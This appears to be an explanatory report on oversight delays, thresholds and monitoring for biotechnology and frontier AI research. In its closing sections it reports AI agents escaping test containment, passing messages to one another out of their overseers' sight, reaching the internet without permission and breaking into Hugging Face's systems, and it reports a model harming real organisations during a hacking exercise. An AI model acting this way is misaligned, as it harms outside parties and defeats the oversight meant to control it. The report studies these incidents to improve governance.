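# Fast accountability for biotechnology and AI research

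## What accountability means here and why oversight falls behind

Fast accountability means that oversight catches a dangerous line of research early enough to change its course, and that the overseers are answerable for their decisions. The need is pressing in the life sciences, where an experiment can give a virus new properties, and in artificial intelligence (AI), where the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models release new versions every few months. Governments usually manage such hazards with statutes, funding conditions and agency rules, which take months or years to write.

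Overseers in both fields often have to judge where a line of research is heading and what its next steps would make possible, rather than a finished result. A harmless experiment may be the last step before a harmful one. Their job is harder than ordinary safety inspection because what they need to prevent has not happened yet.

### Who answers to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than common usage. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and people often use "accountable" as a compliment, much like "fair" or "open".

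The forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. They need not follow, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only handing over information. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular body has to examine them. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later separated this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organisation. Accountability as a mechanism is the useful sense for designing oversight, because anyone can check whether its parts exist.

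In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory alters influenza viruses on a government grant. The laboratory is the actor, and its forums include the university's biosafety committee, the funding agency and government inspectors. The grant terms and the law require the laboratory to explain its protocols, containment and any surprising result. The committee can ask why the laboratory needs live virus, and the agency can withdraw the money.

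Every element is there on paper, but Bovens describes two problems that would trouble such a laboratory. The first is "many eyes", where each forum applies its own criteria. An inspector checks the air filters and a funder checks the grant terms, but perhaps neither asks where the next experiment leads. The second is "many hands", where a technician, a postdoctoral researcher, the head of the laboratory and a safety officer all contributed, so it is unclear who should answer. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, every member, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens finds the last option morally the most adequate, but it is likely to be slow because someone has to reconstruct who did what. If an experiment has to be stopped this week, it makes more sense to hold the organisation to account first and assign individual blame later.

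In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let the nonprofit evaluator METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered.

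This arrangement had an actor, a forum, an explanation and a judgement. The obligation was weak, though Bovens allows for self-imposed ones, such as voluntary audits. The main gap was in consequences. Like METR, audit offices usually cannot enforce their findings, but a parliament backs them and can press a minister. METR had no such backing, and outside readers could not inspect most of the key evidence. The only consequence left was bad publicity, as when Naam (2026) called the redactions irresponsible in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

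Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Ordering researchers to stop an experiment is control. Accountability is when the researchers have to explain what they were doing, or when whoever gave the order has to justify it to a court, a legislature or some other forum. An oversight system can be strong on one of these two kinds of accountability and lack the other entirely.

### Why rules arrive late

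David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in Britain, described the underlying difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, when it is still easy to change, nobody can predict its effects well enough to know what to control. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

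The "pacing problem" is only about speed. The technology writer Larry Downes argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. This is different from the Collingridge dilemma, although Adam Thierer, a policy researcher at George Mason University, treats the two ideas as nearly the same. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have solved the pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma because it would not know what the law should require.

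Precaution is one answer. In its strong form, innovators must prove that a product will do no harm before anyone may use it, and critics object that hardly anything new could pass. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment takes a milder position, that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Collingridge preferred disciplined trial and error, with decentralised decisions, flexible designs, small changes and quick, inexpensive learning. That is good advice for most technologies, but it fits badly where one error may be irreversible, as with an engineered virus outside the laboratory or a trained model that anyone can download.

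In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue from the history of the internet that early technical and policy choices lock in later ones, which is a reason to move early. Their report also illustrates the pacing problem, since it took about nine months to produce and, by design, endorsed no particular bill. California's governor requested it in September 2024, a draft came out in March 2025, and the final version followed in June.

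*Structuring Institutions for Responsible and Accountable Science* (Douglas, 2023) recounts how American research oversight grew mostly out of scandals. In the Tuskegee study, doctors observed Black men with syphilis for forty years without treating them. The public learned of the study in 1972, and in 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which gave local review boards full authority over research on people. A national commission published ethical principles in 1979, but a common federal rule did not follow until 1991.

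Under that rule, review boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Their job is to protect the people enrolled in a study, not to assess whether the findings could help someone build a weapon. A government that wants a forum for that question has to create one or give the job to another body.

### The response chain

The response delay is the time from the first sign of a problem to effective action. It has four parts:

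**total delay = detection + reporting + decision + action**

Detection ends when someone recognises what the sign means. Reporting ends when a person with the authority to respond learns of it. Decision ends when that person chooses a response, and action ends when the response takes effect, for example when the samples are locked away or the training run is halted.

Adding up the time each stage takes shows where a reduction would help most. Suppose detection takes 14 days, reporting 15, decision 60 and action 31, for a total of 120. Halving the decision time would reduce the total to 90 days, while cutting reporting to a single day would reduce it only to 106. Stages can also overlap, as when an authority imposes a provisional stop before it has finished deciding.

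The rules that govern this chain can also be revised, but this happens more slowly. A revision changes what counts as a warning sign, who must report it and who may stop the work. It shapes every later response but seldom arrives in time for the present one. The US government, for example, took 441 days to replace its policy on dangerous pathogen research. Adaptive regulation, meaning rules that include arrangements for their own revision, is an attempt to make revision faster.

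### What a delay costs when the target is moving

AI is unusual in that we can estimate how much the technology advances during a delay. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the trend holds, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) during a delay of *d* days.

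This estimate implies faster growth than older ones. METR (2026) gave a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025. The table shows the growth at both rates.

| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 110 days | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 120 days | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 441 days | 16 times | 4.2 times |

At the faster rate, the nine months that California's report took would cover two and a half doublings, or nearly a sixfold increase.

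Detection alone can take two weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that a single evaluation takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, partly because reviewers have to check whether the model cheated, and some models are never evaluated. The test tasks can also be too short to measure a model's abilities reliably. In May 2026, METR warned that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and a suite with much longer tasks came with the November update, 196 days later. At the current rate, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 3.4 in between.

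To find a model's horizon, METR estimates how long human experts need for each task, mostly by paying them to try it, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to that time. The horizon is the human task time at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score the answers. The human testers, like the models, start each task with little background, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for a day. The horizon also does not measure how long a model can run unattended. If it doubles, that does not mean the danger has doubled, because it tracks skill at certain kinds of work, and harm depends on many other things.

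The time horizon at any point in the trend is uncertain. In METR's January 2026 suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human completion times; the rest had estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March thought that much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The task suites differ, so the comparison is loose, but this figure is quite close to Cotra's January forecast.

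The growth rate is more certain than the level. In a reanalysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Still, if the 110-day doubling time is off by 10% either way, growth over a 441-day delay could be anywhere from about 12 to 22 times. It remains untested whether METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

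Equal multiples in time horizon can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. The earlier tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, which is mildly reassuring for anyone using the formula on today's much longer horizons.

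The most serious doubt is whether the trend holds for real research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the speed-up mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Even on these tasks, though, newer models improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

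Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Slower growth would lower the growth factors in the table, whereas overestimating every horizon by the same proportion would not change them, because they are ratios. The comparison is limited because it converts scores on a different index into time horizons and has little or no data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

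How much the disagreement matters for oversight depends on the length of the delay. Over 15 days it hardly matters. Over 441 days the change could be fourfold or sixteenfold, or less than either if Naam is right about real work. A rule-maker who accepts only the fourfold figure would still be regulating models that had changed a lot since the first warning.

### Where each field can be stopped

The 110-day figure does not cover pathogen research, where the pace depends heavily on cell cultures, animals and physical space. The two fields also differ in where an authority can exert control.

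In biology, public money pays for much of the research that worries overseers, so a funding agency can attach conditions to a grant, ask for reports and stop paying. The most hazardous work needs a containment laboratory, which an inspector can visit and close. It also needs materials, such as pathogen samples or made-to-order DNA, which suppliers can refuse to send. These controls are weakest against privately funded groups and knowledge already published.

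Private money pays for most frontier AI, so a threat to withdraw grants would achieve little. A threat to restrict computing power would achieve more. Bommasani and colleagues say the underlying models need large amounts of data and computation, and for now only a few companies can afford to build the most capable ones. An authority therefore has few companies to oversee, but those companies hold most of the evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues find "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. A finished model is also far easier to copy than a laboratory, so closing a data centre does not recall a model that its developer has already published for download.

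Accountability probably fails at different stages in biotechnology and AI. A funder of biology can require information as a condition of the grant, but may then take months to decide what to do with it. In AI, the first two stages look weaker, since outsiders often learn only what a developer chooses to show them or what the law requires it to disclose.

### Acting too late and stopping harmless work

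Overseers should not stop everything suspicious at once, because they can err by stopping harmless work as well as by acting too late against dangerous work. Stopping harmless work also hurts people, such as patients who wait longer for a vaccine. It can even delay action against dangerous work, because researchers who expect an alarm to shut down their laboratory have a reason to keep quiet.

Suppose a line of research has probability *p* of being dangerous. Let *L* be the loss from letting it run if it is dangerous, and *C* the loss from stopping it if it is harmless. Stopping is the better bet when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *C*, any chance of danger above 1% is enough to justify stopping. Most of the research stopped near that threshold would be harmless, but stopping it would still be the right decision on the evidence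 available. This is hard to explain to the people whose work has been stopped, which is one reason the decision needs a forum.

The numbers are rarely this clear, and Douglas warns against enforcing vague standards when they aren't. "Do no harm" cannot be the minimum standard for science, because good findings often hurt somebody, such as an industry that then faces new regulation. "Do not make the world worse" is more plausible but too vague to enforce. Even for a drought-resistant wheat, the answer would depend on where farmers grow it, who owns the patents and what happens to native plants. Douglas argues that if a committee could punish scientists under such a standard, those with political power would use it to punish unwelcome results. Douglas would therefore hold scientists accountable only to minimum standards that can be stated precisely in advance, and would offer them help rather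 than enforcement for the rest.

This warning is more pressing when decisions are quick, because overseers applying a vague standard in a hurry have little time to give reasons and are easier to pressure. But the research that most needs a fast response may be the kind that nobody foresaw well enough to write a precise standard for, and Douglas's rule would then leave overseers with only advice and persuasion. Varying the length of the halt would partly solve this problem. The loss *C* grows with every day that harmless work is stopped, so evidence that justifies a two-week halt may fall well short of justifying a year-long one.

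## Deciding in advance what should trigger a response

A threshold is a level of capability, risk or harm, set in advance, at which a stated response is due. It saves time in the decision stage of the response chain. Without one, overseers who receive a warning have to argue about what counts as dangerous, often with people who would lose money or a publication if the work stopped, and the work continues in the meantime. If a threshold is already set, they only need to establish whether the work has reached it.

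In April 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tested an unreleased model, Astra, and concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level. By the next day it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. Because OpenAI treated a failure to rule out the level as enough reason to act, it started almost four weeks before that confirmation.

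### Choosing what to measure

Nobody can measure danger directly, so a threshold must use a proxy. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and the usual proxies have different weaknesses.

| Trigger | Time to check | Ease of evasion | How soon it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Short; a developer can estimate it before training | Fairly easy, by adding abilities after the main training run | Within a few years |
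| Measured capability | Weeks for tests on a computer, longer for laboratory trials | Possible with weak tests, or if the model underperforms | Slowly for the definition, quickly for the tests |
| Harm caused | Long; the harm has to happen and someone has to trace it | Hard to deny once known, but possible to conceal | Hardly at all |
| Company size | Very short, from accounts or user numbers | Easy through a small subsidiary, unless the rule counts affiliates | Slowly, but small companies can build capable models |

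Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if its training compute exceeded 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, set its threshold at 10^26 and reserved its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such figures go out of date quickly. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, the illustrative rate in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 in two years, and a rule fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover it. Developers can also make a model more capable after the main training run, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues,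 2026) cites evidence that using a model of a given ability became over 280 times cheaper in the two years to late 2024. Lower prices let people use more computation when they run a model, and a threshold on training does not count that computation.

A capability threshold is closer to what matters, but somebody has to run the tests, and they can miss abilities if the testers don't try hard enough to draw them out. Harm is harder to dispute, but it is the last of these triggers to occur. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A response that waited for harm on that scale would come too late to be useful. Lesser harms can still trigger a report, as some do under California's definition of a reportable incident.

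Combining the measures therefore makes sense. Compute or revenue can determine which developers must run tests, capability can trigger safeguards, and harm can trigger a response to whatever the tests missed. Bommasani and colleagues add that policymakers should be able to replace a measure as well as update its threshold. Biology has a similar trade-off. A list of pathogens is quick to check, but an altered organism may not be on it, and US policy has moved from lists towards definitions based on outcomes.

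### If-then commitments

The best-known way to tie thresholds to responses is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky described in a primer published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank. If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and if necessary must delay the model until they are ready. People who disagree about whether a dangerous capability will ever arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and nobody has to slow down before then. Transformer, an AI news publication, also credits METR, the researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government with originating the idea.

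Later that year, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that could deserve this kind of preparation. By then, companies had begun to publish safety frameworks, which state which capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers those of twelve developers.

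The commitment saves time only if the developer specifies in advance the trigger X, a test for it, a definite response Y, and a person with the authority to decide. The frameworks differ a good deal in how much of this they specify.

### One biological threshold in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that would help people with modest skills or resources make biological weapons. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force when Astra triggered it, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

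| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining, and using, weapons with catastrophic potential | "Meaningful" help to novices in creating known threats, beyond the tools of 2021 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
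| Test | No fixed test; staff weigh evaluations and other evidence in a risk report | Evaluations designed to indicate when a model may have reached the level | "Early warning" evaluations, with an alert set slightly below the level |
| Promised response | Maintain or improve existing protections, such as filters on dangerous content | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | Recommended security measures, and a written safety case before outside release |
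| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight by a board committee | The "appropriate governance function" |

OpenAI and Google compare their models with fixed baselines. This is useful because, if a developer compared each model only with the one before, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold.

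The promised responses differ more at the next level up. OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's higher level covers a model that could replace the few hundred leading specialists from whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detection. Google has no higher level for biological weapons, but in April 2026 it added a lower one for attacks that would be significant but not severe.

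In all three cases, the company itself makes the decision. When the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, Anthropic also requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

All of the thresholds are less precise than they look, because words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave much to be argued over later, and the evidence has been slow to settle those arguments. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it explained a rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory to find out. The results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models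 are available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards in May 2025 without first establishing that they were needed. The next month, OpenAI executives warned that upcoming models would soon reach the company's own high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). In practice, companies have often responded because they could not rule the danger out. This approach is quick and cautious, but Anthropic found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for getting other companies and governments to act.

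### Revisions as the thresholds came closer

Anthropic published seven new versions of its policy between March 2025 and July 2026, five of them within 134 days. Google published three in about the same period. OpenAI published one in April 2025 and was working on another by August 2026. Critics accuse the companies of loosening their commitments as their models approach the thresholds.

The charge is best supported in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it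 has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both promises depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic says it will often lack.

The timing also looks bad. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published the rewritten policy two weeks later.

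Anthropic replies that a promise to stop alone could make the world less safe, because if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says that some of the safeguards it had envisaged may be impossible for a single company, and cites a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also took on new duties, including a public risk report every three to six months and outside review of some of them.

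*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, partly accepts this defence. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company will not keep, but that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This seems right. Anthropic has good reasons to doubt that it could have kept the old promise, but those reasons also imply that the promise was never as firm as it sounded.

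OpenAI and Google also make allowances for rivals' weaker safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 revision let it "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without similar protections, although it said it would not do so lightly, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). Google counts the weaker safeguards of comparable public models as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Each such judgement may be correct, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one lowers the standard for all, and the total risk can rise without anyone breaking a commitment.

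In 2025, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of dangerous capability, saying that it did not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that a societal response to persuasive AI does not relieve the company of responsibility.

The Astra case supports both sides. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. But the framework had set the trigger in advance without settling much of the response. It called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and the 2025 text had left that standard open. OpenAI paused only part of the work, wrote the stricter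 controls itself and judged them sufficient. It released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after its first public warning.

OpenAI argues that its protections work. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, and further layers of filtering and monitoring back up these refusals. However, OpenAI both set the standard and ran the tests. There is also a dispute about who was left to apply the standard. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this.

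Legislators have begun to give these documents legal weight. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that hold developers to safety commitments. These laws make published promises harder to ignore, but they also give cautious companies a reason to promise less.

### When most alarms are false

Even a clear threshold with a good test will produce many false alarms if real danger is rare. Suppose an overseer screens 1,000 projects, of which 10 are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

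- dangerous projects flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- harmless projects flagged: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5
- chance that a flagged project is dangerous: 9 / 58.5 = 15%

The overseer has about 59 flagged projects, and roughly five in six are harmless. If only 1 project in 1,000 were dangerous, a project flagged by the same test would have less than a 2% chance of being dangerous.

The first response should therefore cause little disruption and be reversible, such as a two-week hold on the next experiment while a different team checks the project. If this second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it would flag an average of 8.1 of the 9 dangerous projects and about 2.5 of the 49.5 harmless ones. A project flagged twice would then have a 77% chance of being dangerous.

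Stopping all 59 projects for a year at the first alarm would block 49.5 project-years of harmless work. Holding them all for two weeks, then stopping those that the second check confirms for a year, would block about 4.4. But the second check would wrongly clear an average of 0.9 dangerous projects, in addition to the one that the first test missed.

Costlier action is justified when the expected harm averted exceeds the cost of stopping. The earlier rule, with *p* as the probability of danger, *L* as the loss from letting dangerous work run and *C* as the loss from stopping harmless work, assumed that stopping averts all the harm. If it averts only a share *a*, because someone else would carry on the same work, the condition becomes:

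***paL* > (1 − *p*)*C***

If stopping would avert all the harm, a year-long stop after one flag is worthwhile when *L* is more than 5.5 times *C*. After two flags, the threshold falls to about 0.3 times *C*. If half the harm would happen anyway, both thresholds double. In their argument about rivals, the AI companies are in effect claiming that *a* is small when one developer stops alone.

The case for waiting for a second check is weaker when the possible harm is very large. In this example, stopping everything at once would prevent another 0.9 dangerous projects on average but lose 45 project-years, which is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 50 times *C*. The harm from a possible pandemic could easily exceed that threshold. In that case, the overseer should keep the hold in place until the projects have been through a much more sensitive check that almost never clears a dangerous one.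 In practice, the error rates are usually uncertain because there are few confirmed dangerous cases to try the test on.

### Signs of a bad threshold

If a threshold sets off constant alarms, it may be too low, or the test may no longer distinguish one case from another. Anthropic's quick biology tests had this problem once its models passed most of them. In October 2024 the company also decided that its original threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own did not justify stronger safeguards, so reaching it would prompt more testing instead. Google allows itself to move an alert if a model sets it off while still far from the critical level. These changes can be sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or loosening its standards unless it publishes the evidence that the alarms were false.

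A threshold that never triggers a response is harder to diagnose, because the work may be safe or the test may be missing the danger. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, and so could have understated what the model could do. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. An overseer can check a test by slipping in cases already known to be dangerous and seeing whether it detects them.

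Disputes over meaning are the third sign. In February 2026 Anthropic defined one threshold partly as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers thought this referred to the pace of AI progress and others to the productivity of researchers, so the company clarified it in April. It revised the threshold again in July to exclude a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress is steady or slowing, and conceded that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly called OpenAI's High threshold for hacking "pretty vague" and pointed out that AI could hugely strengthen human attackers before it automated their work. Rule-makers could catch some of these problems before adopting a threshold by asking several assessors to apply the draft separately to the same past cases. If the assessors disagree after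 weeks of studying the cases, they are unlikely to agree in an emergency.

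## Monitoring research while it is under way

A threshold has no effect until somebody notices that the work has reached it. A committee can only approve a plan at the start, and research often departs from its plan, so somebody has to keep checking the work once it is under way. Checking often can matter more than checking carefully.

### Biosafety committees and the yearly review

In the US, the main local body overseeing biology research is the institutional biosafety committee. Research institutions must have one if they take money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work with engineered genetic material. Under NIH guidelines, the committee has at least five members, including two with no other tie to the institution. Before riskier experiments begin, it reviews the researcher's description of the organism, the planned changes and the containment, and decides whether the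 work may go ahead. Since June 2025, institutions have also had to publish the minutes of the committee's meetings. A private company that takes no such funding may not have a committee.

The guidelines tell committees to review approved work periodically, and many do so once a year. Much of this review is paperwork in which the researcher reports what has changed. If an experiment gives a surprising result in its second month, the committee may not hear of it until the twelfth unless the researcher reports it sooner. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous listed pathogens get closer attention. They must register with a federal programme whose inspectors can arrive unannounced, though a registration can last three years.

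A simple calculation shows how much the interval matters. Suppose reviews come every *T* days, a problem begins at a random moment between two of them, and each review has a chance *q* of catching it. The average time until someone catches it is:

***T*(1/*q* − 1/2)**

When a problem arises, the next review is half an interval away on average, and each review that misses the problem delays its discovery by a full interval. A careful yearly review with a 90% chance of catching a problem finds it after 223 days on average. A crude daily check with only a 20% chance finds it after four and a half days on average.

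Daily checks have two drawbacks. If each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a yearly review will flag a harmless project about once in 20 years, while daily checks will flag it about 18 times a year. The formula also treats each check as an independent chance to catch a problem, so it overstates the benefit of daily checks if they have a blind spot and miss the same problem every day.

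Some experiments still need approval in advance, because the first success could itself be the disaster, and detecting it four days later would be too late. Committees are best at stopping dangers that someone could foresee from the plan, and continuous observation is meant to catch the others.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA orders provide another checkpoint while biology research is under way. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, which can check each order before shipping it. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of known toxins and pathogens, and an expert looks at the matches. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. Because these checks happen at every order, they can reveal a change in the research's direction months before a yearly review would.

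The legal duty to screen is weak. In the US, a 2024 White House framework directed federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, which put indirect pressure on sellers. An executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the deadline passed without a new version. The British government's guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree before the proposal becomes law. Many large companies have screened voluntarily for years, at their own expense, while competing with companies that do not.

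A Microsoft-led study in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), tested how well DNA screening software works. The team designed more than 76,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern on a computer and ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening programs. Results varied widely, and one program missed most of the variants. The researchers reported the results to the makers in confidence, and the makers updated three of the four. After the updates, the programs caught on average 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the original protein.

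The makers closed most of the gap with patches before the paper made it public on 2 October 2025, which was the right order. But the project had begun in 2023, so the whole cycle was slow by the standards of software security. About 3% of the most likely variants still got through, and it is unclear how many of those would have been harmful because nobody made the proteins in a laboratory. The patches also protect only the companies that install them.

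### Watching AI models at work

AI developers can observe their research far more closely than a biosafety committee can observe laboratory work, because computers can record everything a model does. The transcript, or record, of a run contains the model's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Software can read the transcript during the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, announced at the end of August 2026, that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because it acts before anyone reviews its decision, a false alarm ends one task needlessly and takes up a person's time.

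Outsiders see much less. Private evaluators such as METR, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mostly test a model for a limited period, often shortly before its release. They resemble the biosafety committee more than the classifier. Their tests can still lead to quick fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that it had fixed them within one business day. But both government bodies began by working under voluntary agreements with developers, and testing a nearly finished model provides little information about what happened during months of training.

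Evaluators can also cause incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and disabled some of its usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI reported this on 4 August 2026 and no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests. Anthropic published its own assessment of the model's behaviour 80 days later, alongside an independent report.

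### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share models and data. The test was supposed to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's agents (copies of a model that use software tools to work on tasks) had been leaving messages for one another on an internal service since the spring. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The source for the 27 June alert is Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

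| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents | 0 |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | 14 |
| Late May | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | 14 to 19 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the run continue | 46 |
| 4 July | The overloaded internal service fails | 53 |
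| 8 July | Agents have a new message board and internet access again | 57 |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 59 to 62 |
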